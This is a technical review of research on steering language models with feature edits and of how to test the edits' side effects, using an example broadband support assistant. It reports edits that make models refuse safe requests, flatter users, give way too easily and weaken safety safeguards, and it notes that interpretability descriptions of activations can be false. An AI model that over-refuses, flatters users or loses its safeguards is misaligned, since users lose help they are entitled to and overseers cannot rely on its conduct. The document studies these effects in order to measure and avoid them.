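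Accuracy held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how the text changed. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unedited model offered versions with "he" and with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, it used "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it talked about women in elementary teaching instead.

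Side effects also appeared inside the usable range. Moving the gender feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature chosen for immigration changed it by only 3.9%. The immigration feature is described as being about foreigners taking jobs from native workers, so it may be too narrow to affect most of the questions. These figures are probably percentage points, since the study also describes a fall from 25% to almost zero as a 25% decrease.

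Anthropic did not establish the cause, but the appendix reports that putting views on abortion in the prompt, with no edit, also changed the model's answers on immigration. A prompt that generally opposed abortion produced anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, against 16% for one that generally supported abortion rights. The model evidently connects the two subjects by itself, so replacing the edit with a prompt would not remove this side effect. But a prompt that *strongly* supported abortion rights produced anti-immigration answers 41% of the time, so the connection does not follow a simple political scale.

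Some features did what the team had hoped. A feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A similar feature for neutrality also lowered them, but slightly reduced accuracy.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered one model that Anthropic has long since replaced, used 10 samples per question, and applied the edit to the user's question as well as the answer. Later work supports its general findings. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests made it refuse safe ones too. The steering also lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning, and refusals can't explain the loss because the model didn't refuse any of those questions. Yang and colleagues confirmed across many methods that side effects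 generally grow with the intended effect. They also found that side effects tended to be larger on prompts in languages missing from the training examples.

The range from −5 to 5 has no such support. It is specific to one model and one way of scaling features, so a company should not copy it.

### Side effects in X-ray reports

Multiple-choice tests can't show how a side effect changes a document someone will rely on. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer and had GPT-4o label the features. They chose features whose labels predicted especially well when the feature was active, then steered with each one at a strength of 10 on 7,906 cases. A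 language model compared the reports with and without the edit.

Overall, steering caused more off-target than on-target change. The best feature produced a purely on-target change in only 11.3% of reports. Across all features, steering changed nothing visible in about 35% of cases. For some features, more than half of the reports had only off-target changes.

Editing the feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) produced both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports. In one example, the original report stated that there was no effusion and that a patch in the left lung might be an infection. The edited report added a small effusion and said the patch might be atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, though infection was still possible. Effusion and atelectasis often occur together, so the model may have added atelectasis because the edit introduced an effusion. Bouzid and colleagues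 think most of the off-target changes had no such explanation.

A feature labelled as immediate notification by telephone was much worse. In one report, editing it added a collapsed lung and a second effusion but no telephone call. A reader who checked only for mentions of a call would have concluded that the edit was too weak and might have strengthened it.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If the original report said only that nothing had changed and the edited one described the same lungs in detail, the judge could count the extra detail as off-target. If the original report already mentioned effusions, an effusion feature could add little. The researchers also used the same strength for every feature, so some edits were probably too strong and others too weak.

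The study also tested whether how often a feature is active predicts the effects of editing it. Among the features with the best labels, those that were active more often had stronger on-target effects, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Frequency showed no significant relationship with off-target effects.

### Predicting side effects from the SAE

In June 2026, Duan looked for better predictors using existing SAEs and 300 features from each of four existing models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan took 48-token passages from Wikipedia. Some activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and some were chosen at random. The edit added the feature's direction at *α* = 1 to the last token only.

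#### Two measures of a clean edit

*Stability* describes whether an edit does the same thing in different passages. Let Δℓᵢ be the change in the model's scores for every possible next token in passage *i*, and let m be the average of these changes over *n* passages. Then

stability = (1/n) Σ |cos(Δℓᵢ, m)|

A value of 1 means the changes all lie along one line. The measure takes an absolute value, so an edit that makes "sorry" more likely for one customer and less likely for another can still score 1. Duan also calculated a signed version, which suits a translator better.

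*Collateral spread* describes how many other features move. Duan counted the features in a later layer that changed by more than 0.05, took the average over the passages, and divided it by the average size of the change in token scores:

collateral per effect = (later features moved) / (average length of Δℓᵢ)

An edit that moves 12 later features and changes the token scores by 4 units has a collateral per effect of 3. One that moves 15 features but changes the scores by 6 units has a lower ratio, 2.5, so it counts as cleaner. The measure doesn't take into account whether any of those features matter to a user.

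#### What predicted them

Duan calculated four groups of predictors before steering:

- **Geometry:** the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how well the two align, and how crowded the decoder direction is.
- **Activation:** how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features are active at the same time.
- **Direct effect on tokens:** how much the direction changes token scores if no later layer intervenes.

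A regression then predicted each measure for features it had not been fitted on. The combined predictors in this table exclude how strongly a feature is active. All figures are rank correlations.

| Model | Strongest single predictor of a side-effect measure | Combined: later features moved | Combined: signed stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding, for features moved (0.466) | 0.556 | 0.554 |
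| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on tokens, for features moved (0.391) | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of the encoder vector, for signed stability (0.350) | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on tokens, for features moved (0.464) | 0.631 | 0.447 |

Averaged over eight measures, the combined predictors beat frequency alone by 0.39 to 0.45 in three models and by 0.19 in Gemma. They also beat activation strength alone in all four. When Duan adjusted the stability scores for the size of the effect and the feature's usual activation, much of the signal remained in the first three models but little remained in Gemma.

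Llama's correlation for features moved is high partly because the directions in its dictionary differ in length. The same *α* therefore pushes some features further than others, and a longer push moves more of the later layer. Collateral per effect accounts for this difference, and its correlation was 0.474.

#### The test on unseen features

Duan tested whether predicting side effects can help a translator choose features. The test fitted a regression on some of the features, used it to rank the rest from clean to messy, and steered the model on new passages with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes.

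| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (no clear difference) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (no clear difference) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (no clear difference) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

Screening improved both measures in GPT-2, only stability in Pythia, and only collateral in Llama, where collateral fell by about a quarter. The small improvement in Gemma is of no practical use, because random features scored 0.434, almost the same as those screened as clean. Even in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral disappeared when Duan doubled the strength.

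The results also changed when Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a larger dictionary (an SAE with 128,000 features instead of 32,000) and kept everything else the same. The predictors still worked about as well against frequency, but the clean group no longer had significantly less collateral. Ranking by direct effect on tokens now improved stability, which it had not clearly done before. A company can reuse Duan's procedure, but it would have to retest which predictors work, and for what, whenever it changed the model or the dictionary.

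These measurements are also far removed from a customer's conversation. Adding a single unit to one token is a very weak edit, probably under 1% of the activation's length in Gemma, and it barely changed the predicted next word. An edit strong enough to make replies warmer acts on every token and is less likely to follow a first-order formula. Duan didn't test whether features that looked clean in this experiment cause fewer changes in behaviour.

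### When the cheapest feature may be the messiest

The crowded features that Khan and colleagues tested tended to work at lower strengths. In GPT-2, Duan found that crowded features also changed more of the later layer. A translator that picks whichever feature works at the lowest strength could therefore favour the ones with the most side effects.

The overlap rule suggests that the conflict exists but is smaller than it looks. Suppose a crowded feature has an average cosine of 0.32 with its 50 nearest neighbours and works at a strength of 2. It moves each neighbour by about 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 units on average. An isolated feature with an average cosine of 0.10 that needs a strength of 5 moves its neighbours by 0.50, only slightly less. If it needed a strength of 8, it would move them by 0.80, more than the crowded feature does.

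What the neighbouring features do also matters. In the refusal experiments, changing them may have been part of the intended effect. For the support assistant, a sympathy feature would be a good choice if its neighbours were for other kinds of friendliness, but not if they were for agreeing and conceding.

The conflict is a reasonable hypothesis, but the direct evidence for it is thin and so far comes from one small, old model, GPT-2. Duan found that crowding measures alone predicted the number of later features moved with a correlation of 0.433 in GPT-2, but only 0.172 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.054 in Pythia. Khan and colleagues found some of their clearest links between crowding and low strength in Gemma 2 2B, where Duan found only a weak link between crowding and side effects. However, the two studies used different layers and versions of the model, and Khan and colleagues did not measure side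 effects.

The company can test it on its own candidate features without settling the general question. The engineer should run each feature at the lowest strength that makes replies warm enough, because a comparison at equal strength makes features that need less look worse than they would in use. If the crowded feature reaches the target at 0.1 of the median norm and the isolated one at 0.2, the engineer should compare them at those strengths on billing accuracy, agreement with false beliefs and unauthorised refunds.

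## Testing the finished edit against prompting

The broadband company now has a finished edit, which sets a few audited features to the strengths it chose from its sweep. Before any customer sees the edit, the company needs to know whether one line in the assistant's prompt would work as well. It can also use this comparison to separate damage caused by the edit from the drawbacks of warmth itself.

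A full comparison needs four versions of the assistant: one with neither the edit nor the request, one with the request in its prompt, one with the edit, and one with both. Two subtractions then separate the costs:

cost of the request = (result with the prompt) − (result with neither)

extra cost of the edit = (result with the edit) − (result with the prompt)

On the smaller Llama model that Sprejer and colleagues tested, putting the request in a prompt raised exam accuracy by 2.1 points, while accuracy with the edit was 19.9 points lower than with the prompt.

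The second subtraction is fair only if the edit and the prompt make replies equally warm, so an engineer should first adjust the edit's strength to match the prompt. Suppose people prefer the prompted reply 72% of the time. The edit scores 67% at a strength of 0.10 and 75% at 0.15, so it should match the prompt at about 0.13. If the edit lowers accuracy by 1.2 points at 0.10 and by 2.0 at 0.15, it lowers accuracy by about 1.7 points at the matching strength. If the prompt lowers accuracy by 1 point, the edit lowers it by about 0.7 points more.

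The prompt also needs to be well written, because a poor one makes the edit look better by comparison. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on Gemma 2 9B, with scores from 0 to 2. A fixed instruction to bring in a concept, whether or not it was relevant, raised the score for that concept by 1.45 points but lowered relevance to the user's question by 0.51. A prompt that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for each concept raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by only 0.04.

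### What the test has to cover

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides the question of whether an edit changes only what it should into three parts: general abilities, behaviours related to the target, and robustness on unfamiliar inputs. Goyal and Daumé point out that few evaluations test related behaviours. For an edit meant to make an assistant warmer, these include flattering users, giving in to them and making promises.

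| What to test | For the support assistant | What the company could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested behaviour | People compare replies without knowing which version wrote them | A prompt that works equally well |
| Coherence | Repetition counts, and people reading a sample | Warm words in a reply nobody can follow |
| Ability | Questions about bills, policies and faults | Friendly wrong answers |
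| Safety and related behaviour | Overheating routers, harmful requests, false beliefs, demands for refunds | An assistant that gives way too easily |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Other languages, long conversations, messages pasted from a form | An edit that works only on messages like those used to build it |

All four versions should answer the same messages, so that the company can compare them reply by reply.

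### Auto Steer on exam questions

Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer to build the edits. For each of their 14 requests, they ran all four versions on 171 exam questions, three from each of 57 subjects. This produced 9,576 answers from each of two Llama models. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer, which gave GPT-4o-mini text to score for behaviour and coherence.

| Model | Measure | Neither | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
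|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did on both models, but accuracy and coherence fell sharply. Some of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers, because the researchers counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the marker that introduces the final answer. Such replies tended to be incoherent.

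The last column helps to explain the damage. On the 8B model, adding the request to the edited model's prompt raised the behaviour score from 3.34 to 3.86 and also raised accuracy by nearly 7 points. If humour and empathy themselves lowered accuracy, accuracy should have fallen as they increased. The result supports the researchers' view that the intervention does most of the harm. The 70B results fit either explanation, because adding the request to that model's prompt reduced both the behaviour and the damage.

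#### Requests that suit an exam answer

The loss varied greatly between requests. Exam answers are usually professional, diplomatic, analytical and technical without being asked to be, and the unedited models scored about 4 or more out of 5 on these traits. Edits for these traits could add little, and they did modest harm. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% with the edits for "concise" and "diplomatic" and 61.4% with the one for "persuasive".

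Humour, emotion, empathy and motivation were almost absent from the unedited answers, which scored between 1.0 and 1.2. Auto Steer typically raised these scores to between 4 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply. The 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2% with the edit for humour and 33.3% with the edit for emotion. The 70B model generally kept more of its accuracy, but still fell to 36.3% with the edit for motivation.

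A clash between request and task can't fully explain the low scores. The worst result on the 8B model, 24.7%, came from the request to be educational and accessible, which suits an exam question well. Guessing among four options would score about the same. Each of these figures comes from 171 questions and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of "concise" and "persuasive" isn't meaningful, but a fall of 40 points is too large to be chance.

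The study tested only the default strength, on one family of models and one kind of task. The researchers suggest that the default may explain why the smaller model degraded more. The study is still directly relevant to the support assistant because the study's requests concern how a reply reads, while those in most larger comparisons are for topics.

### Twenty-three methods against a written prompt

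SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, fills several of these gaps. It compares 23 methods, including the two kinds of prompt and two forms of retraining, on two Gemma 2 models. It tries each adjustable method at a range of strengths.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One scores how clearly a reply expresses the requested concept, and three cover other languages and dependence on training examples. The remaining eleven look for side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, checkable instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. For a measure where higher is better, the damage is

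D = (score without the edit − score with it) / (range of the scale)

with the sign reversed where lower is better. The overall side effect is the plain average of the eleven:

composite = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₁₁) / 11

A composite of 0.10 means that the eleven scores worsened by an average of a tenth of their range.

No edit on either model expressed the concepts more strongly than the written prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. The strongest candidate was A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

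On English prompts, A-PSR raised the usual combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 1.18 points on the 9B model, and the written prompt raised it by 1.03. Prompting came out ahead only when the comparison also included knowledge, bias, refusals and the other measures.

Giving all eleven measures equal weight is arbitrary, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some other method had both a stronger effect and a smaller composite than the prompt. When any set of weights was equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2% of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it happened in 11% of draws on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. An edit might therefore beat the prompt for a company that cares about only one or two side effects, but the company would have to search for such an edit.

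An SAE feature chosen by its label raised the concept score by only 0.20 points on the 9B model, compared with 1.08 for the written prompt. The requests were themselves feature labels, so no label search could have found a closer match. But nobody had checked these features' effects before using them, so a feature that has passed an audit might still do better.

#### HyperSteer and FLAS in other languages

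HyperSteer and FLAS, the two networks that generate an edit directly from the typed request, did better than single features. The researchers chose each method's best strength on English prompts and kept it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each pair of figures gives the English result and then the average for the other four languages:

| Model and method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Share of the combined gain kept |
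|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, written prompt | 0.96 and 1.03 | 0.11 and 0.20 | 100% |
| 2B, HyperSteer | 0.79 and 0.80 | 0.34 and 0.72 | 57% |
| 2B, FLAS | 1.06 and 0.47 | 0.67 and 0.57 | 43% |
| 9B, written prompt | 1.08 and 1.08 | 0.04 and 0.08 | 95% |
| 9B, HyperSteer | 1.25 and 1.32 | 0.44 and 0.82 | 76% |
| 9B, FLAS | 1.15 and 1.01 | 0.41 and 0.71 | 70% |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 and 1.42 | 0.20 and 0.27 | 96% |

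HyperSteer's concept scores were similar in every language, but its replies in the other languages drifted about twice as far from the user's question, which the concept score doesn't capture. On the 2B model, FLAS had a weaker effect in the other languages, which is probably why its replies there lost slightly less relevance.

The comparison slightly favours the English results, because the researchers chose each strength using the same English prompts they report results on. This small advantage can't explain the doubled loss of relevance. A support assistant that serves customers in several languages needs a separate test in each language.

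### Safety and social behaviour

Exam questions are the easiest test of an edit to run, and they can miss the changes that matter most for a support assistant. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models towards fewer false statements or less bias, among other targets, and measured what happened to everything else. They covered nine areas with 18 datasets. Their measure of unwanted change, which they call entanglement, is

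entanglement = √(average of (score with the edit − score without it)²)

taken over every dataset outside the target area. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. Changes of +6 and −8 points average −1, but their entanglement is 7.1.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour changed far more, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. This category covers whether a model agrees uncritically with the user, favours particular brands, presents itself as human-like or prolongs conversations. The results include all the edits in the study, even those that deliberately weakened refusals to test the models' safeguards.

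The reasoning result seems to conflict with the 20-point loss under Auto Steer, probably because Siu and colleagues used weaker edits. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount. When they dropped that filter, entanglement often more than doubled. A weak edit can evidently leave exam scores unchanged and still make a model flatter users more, which is the failure the broadband company should fear most.

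The direction of a side effect can also depend on the model. Edits meant to reduce false statements moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. So the company can't rely on test results from another model, even for an edit built the same way.

Applying an edit only to prompts that resemble its target usually gave a better balance than applying it to every prompt. This condition worked poorly for bias, because the test prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that it turned the edit on too often. A condition meant to detect upset customers could fail in the same way.

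The plan should include safety tests even when the request has nothing to do with safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that edits built for harmless purposes, such as better-structured output, can weaken a model's safeguards. The company should test all four versions of the support assistant with a standard set of harmful requests and with harmless requests that sound alarming.

### One strength, many kinds of prompt

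In use, nobody readjusts an edit for each message. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength for each method and kept it while they changed the prompts. They set three requirements:

- **Control:** the model gives the target answer with a probability of at least 0.70, which is at least 0.15 above the unedited model. Two further conditions cover accuracy and consistency.
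- **Ability:** accuracy on general tests falls by at most 2 percentage points.
- **Robustness:** the edit keeps at least 80% of its effect in the *worst* of the changed conditions.

The changed conditions included a preamble that gives the model a role, answer options numbered 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and questions converted into Base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits. The measure of robustness is

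retention = (probability of the target answer, changed prompt) / (probability of the target answer, ordinary prompt)

The combined results for refusal cover two methods on four models. None of the eight pairings of method and model met all three requirements, and only one met two.

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the edits. Every pairing failed the control requirement, partly because some of the models already refused often and had little room for a rise of 0.15. The robustness figures are even weaker evidence, because the models, which were all old and fairly small, may have been unable to read Base64. In that condition, the probability of the target answer was between 0.46 and 0.51 for every pairing, about what guessing between two options would give. Testing the unedited models on the same encoded questions would have settled this, but the retention formula doesn't use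 such a test.

Retention also makes weak edits look better than they are. The one pairing that passed the robustness requirement fell to 0.48 with Base64, much like the others. It passed because it had started at only 0.58, so it kept 83% of its score. An edit that fell from 0.75 to 0.49 kept only 65%. SteerScope has the same weakness in a milder form. Its highest retention across languages, 123%, belongs to a method that gained only 0.21 points in English.

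The broadband company can keep the idea but should change how it measures the result. It should hold the strength of the edit constant, vary the messages, and compare the edited assistant with the unedited one on each kind of message. Customers paste in error logs, type in capitals and switch languages halfway through a complaint, even though they won't write in Base64.

### What the side effect ratio hides

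Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, offer a single number for side effects. Their method finds the SAE features whose activity goes with correct answers and turns them up. To check for damage, they compare each answer before and after the edit:

side effect ratio = (answers that changed from right to wrong) / (all answers that changed between right and wrong)

A ratio of 0 means that the edit fixed answers without breaking any, and 0.5 means that it broke as many as it fixed. The ratio can show when an edit with a small net gain also broke many answers, which an accuracy score alone does not show.

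It doesn't reveal how many. On the same set of exam questions, a version that used one feature broke an average of 50 answers and fixed 175, and a version that used several broke 131 and fixed 570:

50 / (50 + 175) = 0.22

131 / (131 + 570) = 0.19

The second version has the better ratio but broke more than twice as many correct answers. The published ratios are 0.25 and 0.19 because the researchers calculated one for each of five runs and averaged them. The second version is better for an exam, since it also fixed far more wrong answers. A company whose customers already rely on the correct answers might well prefer the first.

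The ratio also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the warmer assistant's answers change on 20 of 1,000 test questions, 16 for the better and 4 for the worse. The ratio is 0.2 whether the four new mistakes misstate opening hours or tell customers to keep using an overheating router.

Nor can a ratio for one test reveal damage on another. Cho and colleagues varied the strength of an edit that makes Gemma 2 2B refuse harmful requests:

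| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2.0 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the normal strength of 1.0, the edited model refused more than a fifth of the safe requests. A ratio calculated on the harmful requests leaves out those refusals, and exam accuracy, which hardly changed, doesn't reflect them either. Needless refusals rose ninefold, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the result as a targeted safety improvement.

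A more useful record would show how many answers were fixed and how many were broken in each test. Someone at the company should read every broken answer, which might mean a few dozen replies in a test of 1,000 billing questions.

### Errors of judges and averages

Many of the scores in these comparisons come from a language model's judgement, and there is little evidence that such judgements are sound. Yang and colleagues relied on an earlier check of the same judge and scoring instructions, in which five people each rated 30 edited texts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ones, and people's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other's, so the judge was about as good as another person. But a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, so the score for a single reply is imprecise whether it comes from the judge or a person.

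Sprejer and colleagues didn't check their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against people. They adapted its coherence scale from one that had agreed well with human markers, but they removed one level and merged two others, so the earlier agreement may not carry over. Scoring behaviour and coherence separately causes another problem. With the edit for humour, coherence on the 8B model averaged 1.4 out of 5, while behaviour scores for requests of this kind were typically 4 or more. The judge was probably giving high marks for humour to text that it rated as barely readable.

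A company can avoid this by counting a reply as a success only if it is warm, coherent and correct. Separate averages for the three qualities don't show how many replies have all of them. If 80 of 100 replies are warm, 80 are coherent and 80 are correct, anywhere from 40 to 80 replies could be all three.

An average score can also describe a kind of reply that rarely occurs. Behaviour scores in the Auto Steer study clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that the edits mostly worked completely or not at all. If every score had been 1 or 5, the average of 3.34 would mean that 58% of replies showed the behaviour fully and the rest didn't show it. A manager who read 3.34 as "moderately warm" would misunderstand what customers receive.

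A serious failure can disappear in an average. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, one method on Llama 2 13B kept an average of 98% of its effect across the changed prompts but only 65% in the worst condition. A role preamble had raised the probability of the target answer from 0.75 to 0.88, which made up for much of the loss elsewhere. SteerScope's composite could hide a worse failure. If an edit made a model comply with 66 more harmful requests out of every 100 and changed nothing else, its composite would be 0.66 / 11, or 0.06, which is half of A-PSR's figure.

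Improvement on one measure can be a sign that the model has collapsed. When Cho and colleagues raised the strength of their edit from 1.5 to 2.0, needless refusals fell from 36.7% to 6.5% because the model had broken down and was refusing hardly any requests, harmful or safe.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) found a related problem in edits against social stereotypes. The edits suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only basic training, but in fine-tuned models they mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

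The company's specification already guards against some of this by setting a separate limit for each protected behaviour. The test results should likewise have a separate line for upset customers, for false beliefs and for each language. Any reply that could injure someone or commit the company to a payment should go to a person, whatever the averages are.

### The case for edits

Prompting outperforms edits, but edits have advantages, the clearest of which is adjustable strength. A person can write "slightly warmer" in a prompt, but has no numerical setting for moving the result by a further tenth. In the refusal experiment, setting the edit to half strength achieved more than half of the gain on harmful requests, and the model refused 9.5% of safe requests instead of 21.9%. A company could adjust the strength to choose its preferred balance between refusing harmful requests and answering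 safe ones.

Edits can also have a stronger effect than a prompt. On English prompts, A-PSR raised the concept score on the 9B model by 1.41 points out of a possible 2, compared with 1.08 for the written prompt. The additional side effects may be worth accepting when a weak result would be useless, which isn't the case for a support assistant that only has to be a little warmer.

Yang and colleagues found that methods that learn from example replies generally balanced effect and damage better than directions taken from averages or existing features. They attribute this to training, which uses feedback about the resulting text, while computing a direction from activations does not. This suggests that a better-built edit could do more than Auto Steer's results show.

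However, learned methods need enough examples. With 24 example replies per concept instead of 144, A-PSR raised the combined score on the 9B model by 0.91 points, less than the written prompt's 1.06. Learned methods also return no list of labelled features, so the manager could not strike out an entry before the edit runs.

Edits look even better when compared with retraining. On one set of exam questions, CorrSteer raised Gemma's accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, while retraining raised it to 55.8%. The edit switched 879 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while retraining switched 2,724. The edit's side effect ratio was 0.21, about half of retraining's 0.41.

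Even here, a simpler alternative came close. In one run the edit reached 56.3%, while forcing the unedited model to answer with one of the four letters reached 55.4%. When the researchers removed every feature connected with formatting, the edit still reached 55.1%, so it doesn't help only by improving formatting. The broadband company should likewise include simple alternatives in its test, such as a rewritten template for outage replies.

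The company can also test a prompt combined with a weak edit. Sprejer and colleagues combined the two only at Auto Steer's default strength, where the edit did most of the damage. The company has already found gentler settings in its sweep, so it can add the request to the prompt, run the edit at 0.05 or 0.10 of the median norm, and check whether the combination produces enough warmth with less harm than the edit would cause if used alone to reach the same warmth.

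## Deciding whether to release the edit

The company's test scores cover only the questions someone thought to ask. If nobody asked whether the assistant apologises too much, an edit that puts an apology in every reply can still score well for warmth. Before releasing an edit, the company should also ask people who don't know its purpose to describe its effects.

### Describing the change without seeing the request

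In a *round-trip check*, a reader compares replies from the edited and unedited models to the same messages and describes how they differ. The reader hasn't seen the request, the feature labels or the rubric. Someone else then compares the description with the request. If the request was for "warmer" replies and the reader wrote "apologises more", the company has found a specification error.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026), the closest published work, tries to split a mixed steering direction into its parts. It trains small SAEs, each with 16 features, on the differences between two sets of activations, such as those for medical answers and those for general ones. It then steers a model with each feature's direction on ten general instructions to find out what that direction does. GPT-5.4 compares the steered answers with the unsteered ones and names the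 concept that seems to have been added. A smaller model then rates, from 0 to 2, how well steered answers to 128 other instructions fit that description.

The researchers kept 36 of the 128 directions they found across two datasets, two models and two layers. They discarded irrelevant and duplicate directions as well as those whose scores averaged 1 or less, so 36 out of 128 isn't a success rate. The accuracy of GPT-5.4's descriptions is unknown because the researchers had no human descriptions to compare them with and didn't report how much the judges agreed. They also had no request from a person to compare the descriptions with.

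A manager would still want to know some of the descriptions. For example, one direction from the medical data turned out to mean "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". Someone who had asked for more medical content would probably not have wanted that.

Hiramatsu and colleagues also measured whether a direction adds the same concept to every answer. A model named the most prominent new concept in each of 128 answers, and the researchers averaged the similarity between those names. The original mixed directions scored between 0.14 and 0.24 in seven of eight cases. The eighth scored 0.50. It came from a dataset of many kinds of unsafe answers, but the direction at that layer was narrowly about cyberattacks. An edit can therefore be consistent but much narrower than the data behind it, so its description has to be compared with the request.

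The following is a proposal for how the check could work for the support assistant. Nobody seems to have tested whether it catches errors that scores miss.

1. Ten people each read 20 pairs of replies, with different customer messages for each person, and describe the difference in two or three sentences.
2. A colleague who doesn't know the request matches each description to one of five: warmer, more apologetic, more agreeable, more detailed, or more talk about kindness.
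3. The engineer lists everything in the descriptions that the request doesn't mention, and turns each item into a test.
4. Two more people get pairs in which both replies come from the unedited assistant, to show how readily readers invent a difference.

Guessing would match five or more of the ten descriptions only about 3% of the time. Five correct matches is still a low bar, and the company might reasonably ask for eight. The number of replies also matters. If an edit adds an unwanted offer to 5% of replies, someone who reads 20 pairs has a 36% chance of seeing none, but the offer is almost certain to appear somewhere in the 200. Detecting much rarer failures requires the larger tests described below.

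#### Forecasts as a guide to what to test

Another way to find missing questions is to predict an edit's side effects before running it. Ong and colleagues' forecasts from unedited replies usually got the direction of the strongest effects right but predicted their size poorly. Each forecaster needed only about 1,300 to 2,000 unedited replies, while measuring all the effects took about 128,000 steered replies per model.

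Their results also show that a person can predict little from the names of behaviours alone. When the researchers ranked side effects by how similar the written descriptions of two behaviours were, the correlation with the measured effects was only 0.07 to 0.10. A manager who reads "acknowledges the user's frustration" and tries to guess what else will change may not do much better. The company can use the forecast to add behaviours to its list of tests, but a forecast of no change isn't a reason to remove one.

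### Reading the activations instead

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text, so it could in principle describe an edit without anyone reading the assistant's replies. The company would compare the autoencoder's descriptions of the assistant's activations with and without the edit. However, these descriptions may be false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text a model had been reading, which are easy to verify. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways.

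Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true either. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained two of these autoencoders in the same way, except that one started with Claude's honest descriptions of texts and the other with deliberately false ones. The first recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second recovered 68%. But only 7.6% of the first one's claims about the text were true after training, down from 21% at the start, and only 0.7% of the second's were true.

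More encouragingly, when the researchers in the same experiment added an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. Training seems to remove words that don't help to rebuild the activation, without making the remaining words true. A likely reason is that much of the useful information is in the part about the last token, which even the false descriptions usually quoted correctly. The model was small and the training data limited, so the figures for truthfulness are probably worse than a company would get from a better autoencoder. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more truthful descriptions, although it recovered less of the variation (61%).

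If the autoencoder reads the same layer that the edit changes, it may just describe the vector that the engineer added. A description such as "friendly tone" would then confirm that the edit was on, but not that the replies were friendly. Reading a later layer would be more informative, though an edited activation may differ from anything in the autoencoder's training data.

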